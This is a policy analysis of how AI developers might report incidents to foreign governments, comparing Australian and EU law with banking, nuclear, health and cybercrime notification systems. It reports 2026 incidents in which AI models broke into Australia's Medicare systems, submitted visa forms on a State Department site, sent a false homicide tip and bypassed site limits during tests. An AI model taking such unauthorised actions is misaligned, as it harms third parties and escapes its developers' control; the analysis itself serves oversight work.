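Limited-use protection restricts how authorities may use a company's report against it. Australia has had this protection for cyber incidents since November 2024, under two laws that parliament passed together. One covers information that organisations give to the Australian Signals Directorate, and the other covers information they give to the National Cyber Security Coordinator.

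Suppose criminals hack a retailer and the retailer voluntarily tells the Directorate. Officials may use the information to help the retailer, advise ministers and protect critical infrastructure, among other listed purposes. They may not use it or pass it on to investigate whether the retailer broke a civil or regulatory rule, such as a duty to protect customers' data. Courts cannot admit the report as evidence against the retailer in most proceedings, and the retailer keeps any right to claim legal privilege over documents it shares.

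The privacy regulator can still open its own investigation into the retailer, demand the same facts under its own powers and seek a fine. Officials may also share the information with police investigating a crime by the retailer, although prosecutors generally could not use the report itself in court. A knowingly false report, however, can lead to prosecution.

OpenAI's email almost certainly fell outside these laws. Parliament wrote them for organisations that suffer an incident, but OpenAI's model carried out the intrusion. The company also wrote to Services Australia, which is not one of the two protected recipients. In August, a lawyer could not have assured OpenAI that a prompt and candid message would be kept out of an enforcement case. HeadTopics reported that the Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

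Recommendation 4 of the government's Rapid Review would address that gap. It would give companies that report protections "analogous to existing Limited Use protections", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government has agreed only to explore these protections.

Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence proposed broader protection in its final report than in its October letter. According to Piper Alderman, the letter dealt with information that a frontier AI company discloses voluntarily, while the final report would also cover information that companies must give to certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, and would stop regulators using it to apply penalties. Australia plans to make incident reports compulsory, so protection limited to voluntary disclosures would cover little. As a precedent,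 larger Australian businesses must report ransom payments to hackers within 72 hours, and the law limits how officials may use those reports.

Under the committee's proposal, regulators could still impose penalties and investigate independently, for example by examining the victim's server, interviewing staff or ordering the developer to produce its logs. A company that reported late would presumably still face a penalty, because the regulator could prove the delay from the dates alone.

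A company and a single agency cannot create this protection between themselves, because a memorandum of understanding (MOU) does not bind the police or other regulators. An MOU is a signed statement of intended cooperation that courts normally cannot enforce. The members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to use shared information only for nine safety and security purposes, such as detecting threats and planning incident response. That promise works among companies, which cannot prosecute one another.

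### What the EU protects

The EU's AI Act protects confidentiality but does not limit how authorities use the information they receive. Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and national security interests. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The article also lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements with them. Under such an arrangement, the Commission could pass a developer's report to regulators in Singapore or Australia.

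Article 78 does not prevent the AI Office from opening a case based on what a company reports. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Code of Practice says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This makes it harder for an authority to treat the act of reporting as proof of fault, which is one of the concerns lawyers raise before they approve a report. But the authority can still use the facts in the report, and those may prove fault. The Code is also voluntary, so it would not bind a national court hearing a victim's claim.

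A developer that reports the same break-in to Brussels and Canberra would therefore face different risks with each report, even if Australia adopts the committee's proposal. Its lawyers would probably write one cautious text for both, based on the weaker protection. American claimants could also demand the company's copy in a US court, where an Australian law on evidence has no direct force.

### Does protection lead to more reports?

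A simple model shows what protection can change. Let $F$ be the penalty for the incident, $L$ the extra penalty for hiding it, $p$ the chance that the government finds out anyway, and $r$ the chance that it can prove its case without using the company's report. Reporting with limited-use protection costs the company $rF$ on average, and silence costs it $p(F + L)$. Reporting is cheaper when

$p > \frac{rF}{F + L}$

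Without protection, $r$ is 1, since the report proves the case. If hiding an incident doubles the penalty, so that $L = F$, reporting saves the company money only if the chance of discovery is above 50%. If protection cuts $r$ to 0.3, that threshold falls to 15%. A larger penalty for concealment lowers the threshold in both cases.

Australia had not noticed the Medicare break-in on its own, so $p$ was probably low. By this calculation OpenAI had no reason to write, but it did, without any protection. Companies also worry that staff might talk and that a later discovery would damage their reputation. If a company intends to report anyway, protection matters mostly because it might lead the company to report sooner and say more.

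Aviation has the most encouraging record. In the United States, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others since 1976 on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the names before sharing anything. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The system now receives about 100,000 reports a year, though that total does not show how many pilots would have reported without protection.

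In 2001, Denmark passed a law that made reporting compulsory for aviation staff, promised them confidentiality and protected them from punishment for what they reported. Reports at Naviair, the country's air traffic control provider, rose from about 15 a year to about 980 in the first year. The rise is too large to be chance, but the law made several changes at once, including a penalty for not reporting, so it is impossible to say how much of the rise came from the protection.

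The cyber security evidence is weaker. The Australian Signals Directorate responded to about 1,200 incidents in the year to June 2025, 11% more than the year before, and limited-use protection began during that year. But attacks may also have increased, and the Directorate was alerting many more organisations to suspicious activity.

Companies need more than legal protection to keep sharing information, as an American programme shows. A 2015 law protects companies from liability when they share technical signs of cyber attacks through a government system. The volume shared through that system fell by about 93% between 2020 and 2022, according to the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, although the legal protection had not changed. One large contributor had left over security concerns, and the agency in charge had done little to recruit others. The comparison with AI incidents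 is loose, because the system carries technical data and not admissions of fault.

Aviation's protections mostly cover individuals, who could otherwise lose their licence or job over a report. Engineers are often the first to know about an incident, and a law that protects only the company would do little for an engineer who fears being blamed. A developer can adopt this part of aviation practice without a change in the law by promising not to punish staff who report their own honest mistakes.

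### The objection that protection shields misconduct

A careless company could protect itself by putting every damaging fact into a fast report on the first day, then arguing that regulators may not use any of them against it. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, thinks AI companies are too rich for fines to work and wants criminal liability for the people who run them, Bot Mutiny reported. To someone with that view, limited use would weaken penalties that are already too weak.

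The usual reply is that the law protects the report, not the underlying facts. A regulator can still prove the same facts from other evidence, and lawmakers can exclude the worst conduct from protection. The FAA's waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and EU aviation law withdraws protection for wilful misconduct and serious disregard of an obvious risk.

This reply works less well across borders. An Australian regulator investigating an Australian retailer can get access to the retailer's servers, but it cannot easily get a foreign AI developer's logs. If the host government cannot obtain those logs, $r$ is close to zero and limited use amounts to near immunity.

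Australia could avoid that by letting a developer keep the protection only if it saved the relevant logs, produced them on formal request and reported on time. Under a three-day deadline, OpenAI would have lost its protection on 15 August, long before it wrote to Services Australia.

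## Reporting directly or through the developer's home government

Who can read a report, and who has to keep it confidential, depends on who receives it first. A developer whose model has broken into a foreign hospital could contact that country's government directly, or tell its home government and rely on officials there to pass the warning on. It could also report to a shared international body that alerts its members. No such body appears to exist for AI incidents yet, so the last column of the table describes what one could do.

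| | Company to host government | Through the home government | Through a shared body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fastest, if the company knows whom to call | Slower by however long the home government takes | Fast if the body has staff at night |
| Accuracy | The host can question the engineers | The home government can check the logs, but may shorten or reword the account | Everyone gets the same text, but the body needs its own experts |
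| Secrecy | Fewest readers | The home government's security agencies learn of the weakness first | Many members may see it |
| Rival governments | The company may fear penalties at home | The home government may hold the warning back | Works only if both rivals belong |

Reporting through the developer's home government adds a second government's internal delays. In the Medicare case, the news took four days to cross the Australian government. If it had gone through Washington first and taken as long there, Services Australia would have started work four days later.

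A shared body saves the most effort when there are many countries. Six developers that each kept a contact in all 193 UN member states would need 1,158 pairs of contacts, but only 199 if every developer and state went through one body. Direct contacts are therefore realistic for a developer's main markets, but a model with internet access can damage a server in any country.

The home route also creates a security problem, because the home government would often learn how to get into a foreign server before the server's owner did. American agencies use a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to disclose a newly found flaw or keep it for intelligence or police work. Jay Clayton, who leads the White House's Super Intelligence Force, is also the director of national intelligence. An ally might accept that arrangement, but a rival would probably assume that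 American spies had read the report first and would be unable to check.

Rivalry makes the direct route harder too. If an American model entered a hospital network in Shanghai, the developer's lawyers would hesitate to send Beijing technical details without first asking Washington, which might be slow to answer. The home government could settle this in advance by allowing developers to give any country the few facts needed for a first telephone warning, since these help the hospital and reveal almost nothing about the model.

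The best argument for the home route is that a company may not want to call the host government at all. Suppose a developer would voluntarily warn the host in 40% of cases but would tell its home government in 90%, because the home government can punish silence. The host then hears about more incidents through the home route if the home government passes on more than 44% of the reports it receives. If the developer would warn the host in 80% of cases, that threshold rises to 89%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the choice depends on whether the host trusts the company more than it trusts the home government.

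A company can also use both routes. With the first set of numbers and a home government that passes on half of the reports it receives, a host would hear of 40% of incidents through direct reporting alone, 45% through the home government alone, and 67% through both if the routes worked independently. The host would sometimes get two accounts of the same incident, so the developer should put the same reference number on both.

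### Promises that point to the home government

Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They promised to publish how they manage the risks of their models, except where publication would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information. They also promised to share the details they hold back with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate" (quoted in Belfield, 2025, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*).

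The word "including" allows for other recipients, such as a host government, but the companies named only home governments. The signatories came from several countries, and the home government of Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, is China's. The promise also covers general risk management rather than incidents, so a company could keep it without ever reporting a break-in.

Belfield examines what companies could tell governments before they train a model: the expected dates, the computing power, the likely capabilities, the location of the computers and the security around them. One argument for this is that governments want to be sure nobody is running dangerous or secret training in their jurisdictions, which supports telling the home government. Another is that early notice gives police, cyber agencies and public services time to prepare. That reason applies equally to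 host governments, whose hospitals and ministries face the same models, but the commitments do not treat home and host governments alike.

In late September 2026, six AI companies signed another voluntary document at the White House, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump called its principles "morally binding". Less than two weeks later, the administration demanded incident reports after Anthropic told it about the visa forms.

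### The visa forms and the White House demand

*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) gives the State Department's side of the incident. On Thursday 8 October, Anthropic told the department that one of its test models had submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May through the public form on the department's website. An official said the department had processed none of them and that nobody had compromised or hacked its systems.

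Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the next day. The account mentions the visa case only as an example of a model "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". The company did not name the State Department or the other organisations, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It said that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

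Anthropic therefore notified the White House and the State Department separately, even though both are part of the US government. A foreign ministry has more reason to want to be notified directly.

It was not especially quick, though. The Super Intelligence Force said that Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September, so at least eight days passed before the State Department heard. During that time, Anthropic's Dave Orr told the Australian inquiry that his company would have reported the Medicare breach within days, a description that eight days may only just fit. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the Philadelphia police, who received the false homicide tip from another Anthropic model, called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Most of that delay came before the tip was detected.

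After Anthropic briefed the Super Intelligence Force on 9 October, the task force said the same day that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, calling this "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation". According to Curi and colleagues, the requirement applies to all AI companies, but the task force did not explain how it would enforce this or what the penalties would be.

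The demand is weaker than it sounds, because on 17 October Clayton was still describing mandatory reporting as something the task force was considering, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The task force has until 1 February 2027, 120 days from 4 October, to send the president its recommendations. Until then, American developers have a public order from the White House with no known procedure for carrying it out, alongside the state reporting laws.

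One phrase in the task force's statement is useful to a host government. The task force told Anthropic that it expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". If a model enters a Lisbon ministry's server, the ministry is an entity involved, and on a plain reading the developer should tell it at once. The rest of the statement is about the United States. The task force asked for help for "any harmed Americans" and for cooperation with federal and state law enforcement, but it did not mention foreign governments or promise to pass on what it hears.

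The same incident shows how an account can change when the home government retells it. The State Department said that the forms were unprocessed and the systems uncompromised. The task force, summarizing several incidents at once, described "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". A week later Clayton cited the visa case as a reason for action and said that Anthropic had to help those affected "patch their systems". Patching made sense for a university server where one of the models had exploited a software flaw, but not obviously for a web form that had worked as designed. None of these descriptions is dishonest, but a foreign duty officer who had only the task force's version would have started looking for an intruder.

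Foreign governments also can't easily find out what developers already tell Washington. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review in which developers show the US government new models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the White House planned to keep the review's framework private, and that even the companies involved were largely relying on memory for its terms. The framework contained no process for companies to publicly report incidents that a model causes before its release, like the one that hit Services Australia.

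### The order on Claude Fable 5

A home government can also interfere. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign access to that model and a related one, Mythos 5. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the legal publisher Mondaq.

The order required a licence to export the two models to any country or to give access to any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to the company statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order threatened criminal and civil penalties. *Anthropic in talks with Trump administration to reverse AI model restrictions* (Avcioglu, 2026) reported that it shut out foreign governments, among others, and applied to Anthropic's own foreign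 employees in the United States.

According to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the department restricted access only for foreigners. Anthropic switched the models off worldwide to be sure of complying, because it could not yet tell American users from others.

Officials gave more than one reason. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic AI models being used by foreign military*. Anthropic understood the concern to be a method of getting around a safeguard in Fable 5, and said the method had turned up only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Export lawyers doubted that the department had the power to do this, since customers use the models remotely and export rules did not cover remote access.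 Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. Early cooperation with the home government therefore did not protect the company or its foreign customers.

The department restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited group of vetted users on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported Lutnick's announcement that nobody needed a licence for either model any longer. Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more widely with the government, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026). Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with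 American interests (Bove, 2026).

The reported terms of the order covered the models but not messages about them, so Anthropic could still have called the Australian government during those 18 days. But the order would have damaged an incident contact in at least three ways.

The first is staffing. A duty officer in London, or an engineer in San Francisco with a Canadian passport, could not have accessed the model to reproduce its behavior. If the company had chosen a local contact, which host governments tend to like, that person would have been among the first to lose access.

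The developer's account would also have been harder to check, because a foreign AI safety institute would have needed a licence to test it. If an Australian official had asked in mid-June whether Fable 5 could really do what the logs showed, Australia's AI Safety Institute would have had to take the answer on trust.

The third effect, which is a guess, is that the company's lawyers might delay warnings to foreign regulators. A log of a break-in may contain working attack code that the model wrote. Under the threat of prosecution for exporting the model to foreigners, a careful lawyer would ask the Commerce Department whether the model's output counts before letting anyone send the log abroad. Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily in the first few days after the order, and the dispute still took 18 days to resolve, so a warning held for the department's answer might arrive too late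 to be an early one.

A second order like June's might hurt foreign governments more than the first did. Mondaq noted that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If it can sort its users by nationality, it can obey the next order without switching the model off for Americans. American customers were also locked out in June and had reason to complain, but next time the pressure to lift an order might come only from abroad. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, has already sued over its teams' loss of access.

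However, no host government could have made a developer stop serving a model to the whole world within 90 minutes. If attackers were using a public model to shut down hospitals in several countries, the affected governments might do more good by calling Washington than by calling the company. Washington's power to cut off access is less useful against break-ins like those of 2026, because an order that blocks foreign users does not stop American staff from running an unreleased model in a test with internet access.

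So a host government has good reasons to want the home government informed, but stronger reasons not to depend on it. It could ask the home government for a written assurance that export rules will not apply to incident reports, or to the access that named contacts and foreign institutes need to check them. This assurance would be easier to get before an incident than during one.

### Shared bodies in late 2026

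The nearest thing to a shared body is the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits the work, which is mainly research, shared testing methods and joint tests of models.

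The founding mission statement does not oblige members to warn each other about incidents, and it contains no request for developers to send reports to the network. The members have no shared duty desk. The network seems to have played no part in the Medicare case. Australia and the developer's home government both belonged to it, but Australia's AI Safety Institute still had to wait for the Australian government to pass on the news.

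The network could still be useful after an incident is reported. Its members know one another and understand the tests, so an institute in Singapore could ask its British counterpart whether a developer's account was plausible. The Singaporean institute would first need permission to share the report. China was not a founding member, which limits what the network could do about incidents between China and the United States, the two countries with the strongest developers.

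Britain's proposal would bring those two together. The country holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China, in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
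- developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and "quick to report incidents";
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second guardrail is the one relevant to incident contacts, but it omits most of the details they would need. Burnham has not said what counts as an incident, how soon it should be reported, or which government should receive the report. "Governments" could mean the developer's own, and a company could then satisfy the compact by reporting only to Washington. Nor does the plan require a government that receives a report to pass it on. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these might fill some of the gaps. One sentence would fill the most important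 gap by requiring a government that learns of an AI incident affecting another member to tell that member within a day.

Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute. That offer could be more useful than the compact to a small state with nobody able to judge a developer's logs, and it does not have to wait for a summit in late 2027.

None of these arrangements appears to require anyone to pass on a warning. The sixteen companies promised to share details with their home governments, the task force in Washington demands reports for itself, the network exchanges test methods, and the compact is still a plan.

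### Home and host supervisors in banking

Banks faced a version of this problem in June 1974, when the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt in Cologne while banks in New York were still waiting for it to pay them dollars. Central bank governors from the large industrial countries then set up what became the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which in 1975 issued an agreement known as the Concordat. Under it, supervisors in a bank's home country and in the host country would share responsibility for its foreign offices, so that none escaped supervision.

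The committee revised the agreement in 1983, after the collapse of the Italian bank Banco Ambrosiano. Luxembourg had not treated the group's Luxembourg holding company as a bank, and Italy had not accepted responsibility for it. Under the revised agreement, the home supervisor should monitor the whole group using its combined accounts. The agreement also calls for host supervisors to tell the home supervisor at once about serious problems in a foreign office, and for home supervisors to tell hosts about problems in the parent bank that are likely to affect that office.

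AI incident reporting lacks something like that second request. The request is not legally binding, and the supervisors who wrote it had a shared interest in preventing panics. But it makes passing on a warning a normal part of the home supervisor's job. At present, an American official who called Canberra about an AI incident would be doing a favour.

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) showed how badly the model can fail. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its two main banking subsidiaries were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers ran it from London. It operated in about 70 countries but did almost no business in Luxembourg, whose small supervisory authority could hardly keep track of the bank's business elsewhere. In the late 1980s supervisors from several countries formed a "college" to compare what they knew. The college met but made no one responsible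 for the whole bank, and most of the countries where BCCI took deposits had no seat. Regulators shut the bank in July 1991, after its auditors had documented fraud on a huge scale. An official British inquiry under Lord Justice Bingham criticised the Bank of England for leaving too much to Luxembourg.

Two parts of that failure could recur with AI. A home government may be the official supervisor but lack the means to supervise, as in the United States, where the institute that tests models cannot compel a developer to report. A host government may also supervise less closely because it believes another government is doing so. If the Australian government expects the US government to notify it, it has less reason to set up its own contact, and it will discover the mistake during an incident.

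The Basel Committee responded in 1992 with minimum standards that gave hosts more power. A capable home authority must supervise every international bank as a whole, and both the home and the host authority must agree before the bank opens a foreign office. The home authority must also be able to get information from those offices. If a host decides that a bank does not meet these standards, it may restrict the bank's business or keep the bank out.

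Supervisory colleges survived and became more common. After the 2008 financial crisis, G20 leaders called for one for every major international bank. The home supervisor usually chairs the college, and many colleges have an inner group of the most important host supervisors and a wider group that receives less information. A country can end up in the wider group if the bank's local business is large for that country but a small part of the bank, even though a failure there would do that country the most damage. A college for an AI developer would probably sort countries the same way, by revenue or number of users, but the next ministry server that a model enters could be in any of these countries.

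Host countries also had leverage over foreign banks, which, like drug companies, need their permission to operate. AI developers usually do not need permission, but regulators in a large market could still copy the 1992 approach. They could accept reports through the home government if it has promised in writing to pass them on within a fixed time, and require every other developer to set up a direct line as a condition of selling there.

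## How governments alert each other about nuclear, health and cyber incidents

The Basel agreement called on bank supervisors to pass on bad news but could not oblige them to. Governments have accepted treaty duties to warn each other of nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, and have kept people on call for this for decades. They have also built three networks for cyber incidents, mostly with lighter duties. A company such as OpenAI cannot join any of these systems as a contact, but the systems' records show how often agreed contacts answer and what goes wrong when they don't.

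| System | Who holds the post | What triggers a message | Deadline | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: Early Notification Convention (1986) | A national contact point, always available | An accident whose radiation may cross a border and matter for safety there | "Forthwith" | Exercises, with a full-scale one every three to five years |
| Health: International Health Regulations (2005) | A National Focal Point, which is an office | An event that may become an international emergency | 24 hours after assessment | Yearly check of contact details, some exercises |
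| Police: Budapest Convention, Article 35 | A contact on duty day and night, usually in the police | Another country's request for help with an investigation | No fixed limit | Test messages and exercises |
| Diplomacy: UN directory (2024) | Diplomatic and technical contacts | Each state's own judgement | None | A test message every six months, simulations |
| EU: CSIRTs Network | National CSIRTs | A significant incident that affects another member state | "Without undue delay" | Joint exercises |

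### Nuclear accidents

On the morning of 28 April 1986, a worker at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear power station set off a radiation alarm. Staff looked for a leak in their own plant and found none, because the contamination had blown in from the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow about the radiation, and that evening the Soviet government announced an accident at the Chernobyl power station, almost three days after the explosion.

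Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the Chernobyl explosion. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. A state must warn others when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and affect safety in another state. The treaty text, in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), covers the state's own facilities and those of "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control", so a government must also give warning of an accident at a privately owned reactor.

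After a nuclear accident, the government first notifies the states that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), of the accident's nature, time and place. It sends more details as they come in, including the "assumed or established" cause. This lets a government send its best guess and correct it later, whereas OpenAI waited in August 2026 until it could give a detailed account.

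The Convention sets no figure for how much radiation is significant, so each government judges for itself whether it has to call. Under a 1987 European Community decision, a member state must alert the others when it takes widespread measures to protect its population from radiation. This trigger is harder to dispute, because a government can hardly deny having told people to stay indoors. The same idea would suit AI developers. A company that halts a test because of what its model did to somebody else's system has already decided that the event was serious, and it could call the system's owner the same day.

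Each party to the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident must name a contact point. These contact points and a focal point at the IAEA must be "available continuously" (text in the Irish Statute Book). After the first notice, the notifying state must, as far as is reasonably practicable, promptly answer questions from affected states. Recipients may use the information without restriction unless the sender provided it in confidence.

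The IAEA runs a 24-hour emergency centre and a web portal, USIE, where governments post and read alerts. It tests these arrangements through exercises called ConvEx. The smallest only check that contact points answer, and the largest, ConvEx-3, simulates a severe accident. The latest ConvEx-3 began on 24 June 2025, simulated an accident at Romania's Cernavodă plant and lasted 36 hours. More than 75 countries and 10 international organisations took part, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025). The IAEA, which organised the exercise, called it a success. The NEA reported afterwards that it and its partners were still analysing the results for gaps.

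After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the IAEA at first had difficulty communicating with Japan's official contact point, according to its 2015 report on the accident. Communication improved after the IAEA's director general visited Japan and the agency posted liaison officers in Tokyo. Japan had a designated contact and was not trying to hide the accident, but the people who could have answered questions were probably busy with the emergency. An AI developer could have the same problem if the engineer who understands the model is also the one containing it.

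In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected traces of radioactive ruthenium-106, too little to endanger people there. The IAEA asked governments in the region whether they knew of a source, and none reported an accident. Scientists who traced the cloud concluded in 2019 that it had most likely come from the southern Urals, the site of Russia's Mayak reprocessing plant. Russia denied it. Although the IAEA could question every contact point, it had no power to compel truthful answers.

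### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds 196 states, require each state to have a National Focal Point that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at all times. The focal point is a national centre, not an individual, and all but one state had set one up by 2012, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. Each focal point confirms its contact details to WHO every year.

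To decide whether to notify WHO of an event, a government answers four questions:

1. Is its effect on public health serious?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the four questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. For a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, a single case is enough. An official can answer the questions at night without a general definition of "serious", and a duty officer at an AI company could use a similar list.

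On its own, the 24-hour rule would have the same weakness as the AI reporting laws, because a government that never finished its assessment would never be late. The Regulations partly address this by requiring every state to develop the capacity to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, though this is not a strict limit for each case. If both limits had applied to OpenAI as firm deadlines, its warning about the Medicare entry would have been due by 15 August, three days after its security team recorded it.

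WHO can also contact a government first, asking it to confirm reports from other sources, such as news sites or doctors. The government must send a first reply within 24 hours. WHO may keep its source's identity secret if there is good reason. Governments should also tell WHO, as far as practicable, about health risks they discover outside their own territory.

WHO used this power at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, its office in China first learned of the outbreak from a statement about cases of viral pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health authority. WHO asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January, and officials provided it on 3 January. The answer took about two days instead of one, but it might have taken longer if WHO had had no right to ask.

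Two international reviews published in May 2021 emphasised different problems with the pandemic response. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response judged the alert system too slow and the Regulations too cautious for a fast-moving virus. A committee that reviewed the Regulations thought they were mostly sound, but that governments had not built what they had promised, including focal points with enough authority. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 require each state to have a national authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. This should help with the problem the committee identified if the new authority has more influence over other ministries than the focal points have had.

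### What the focal points said about themselves

The best evidence about the focal points dates from just before the pandemic. Packer, Halabi and colleagues (2021), in *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, sent 56 questions to all 196 offices in October and November 2019, and 121 answered at least some of them. Almost all the respondents knew whom to call at WHO, and 96% thought that they had the expertise to discuss an event. Their difficulties were mostly inside their own governments:

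- more than 10% said that their country had no system to make the office reachable at all times;
- about 17% lacked adequate information technology;
- more than 35% needed officials elsewhere in government to clear a notification;
- only 55% thought that most or all of their colleagues in other ministries knew how and when to involve them.

Clearance probably delays notification. Of the respondents, 69% said they usually notified WHO within 24 to 48 hours of determining that an event was notifiable, and 28% said they needed 48 to 72 hours. Some of the first group may have just met the 24-hour deadline, but the second group, by its own account, usually missed it. A developer whose duty officer needs approval from three departments would face similar delays.

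In the survey by Packer and colleagues, 53% of respondents said that concern about what WHO would do with the information affected timely notification, and about as many were unsure how to report an event. Respondents also worried about confidentiality (45%), damage to their country's image (40%) and harm to tourism or trade (33%). These fears have some basis. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, Britain and several EU countries stopped flights from southern Africa within days. Governments hesitate for much the same reasons as companies do, and the Regulations offer them no equivalent of Australia's limited-use protection.

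A companion paper, *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations*, found no evidence that governments broke the rules on purpose. That finding deserves some caution, since officials were describing their own conduct in research that WHO had commissioned. About 5% of the survey's respondents said they had at some point decided not to notify, and one gave "maybe fear of its impact" as the reason. The 75 offices that did not take part may also be the hardest to reach, in which case the survey makes the system look better than it is.

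The focal point also depends on reports from lower-level staff. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, half of the field epidemiologists surveyed said that a shortage of staff had a high impact on reporting. About 43% said the same of staff not knowing how to report, and 39% of staff not knowing what to report. The survey was small, with about 56 respondents. AI developers have a similar weak point, because the duty officer can't hear of odd behaviour in a log unless the engineer who sees it knows that it is reportable.

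WHO also runs exercises, though fewer countries join them than join the nuclear ones. In April 2026, 26 countries and territories spent two days responding to an outbreak of a fictional bacterium and testing how information moved between them and WHO, according to *Practicing today for tomorrow's emergencies* by EMPHNET, a regional public health network.

### Police contacts and the evidence in a developer's logs

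Article 35 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty, requires each party to name a contact point that is available day and night. The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the treaty, keeps the directory and runs the annual meeting. In November 2025, 81 parties had contact points, 68 of them in the police, according to the Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2025). The directory lists details, languages and instructions for each contact, and the secretariat sends members updated versions.

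Investigators use the Council of Europe's network of 24/7 points of contact to ask their counterparts abroad for help, above all to save electronic evidence before somebody deletes it (Council of Europe, *Ninth annual meeting of the Network of 24/7 points of contact*, 2025). Nobody has to report incidents through the network. In a test on 7 June 2023, 24 of the 68 parties replied within 15 minutes, 42 within an hour and 61, or about 90%, by the end of the day (Council of Europe, 2023).

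The 24/7 contact network under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime does not connect companies, but it could help governments establish the facts of an AI incident. The United States and Australia are both parties to the Convention. If Australian police were investigating a break-in by an American developer's model, they could ask the American contact to have the developer's logs preserved while they prepared a formal request for the contents. The Convention requires preservation for at least 60 days. The Australian government would then depend less on the company's own account.

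However, the network serves criminal investigations. The Convention defines illegal access to a computer as an intentional act, and it is unclear whose intention counts when a model breaks into a server without being told to. In the Medicare case, the Australian Federal Police opened no investigation, so there was no request to send through the network.

### The UN directory and its test messages

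The United Nations has a newer and much broader list, a global directory of cyber contacts. Experts from a group of governments proposed it in 2015, and it opened in May 2024, according to *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026), a history published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. That took nine years, compared with the five months that governments needed after Chernobyl. Each state may nominate diplomatic and technical contacts, and using the directory is voluntary. States have no set list of events they must report and no deadline. Governments had still not agreed a standard form for messages when their working group ended in 2025.

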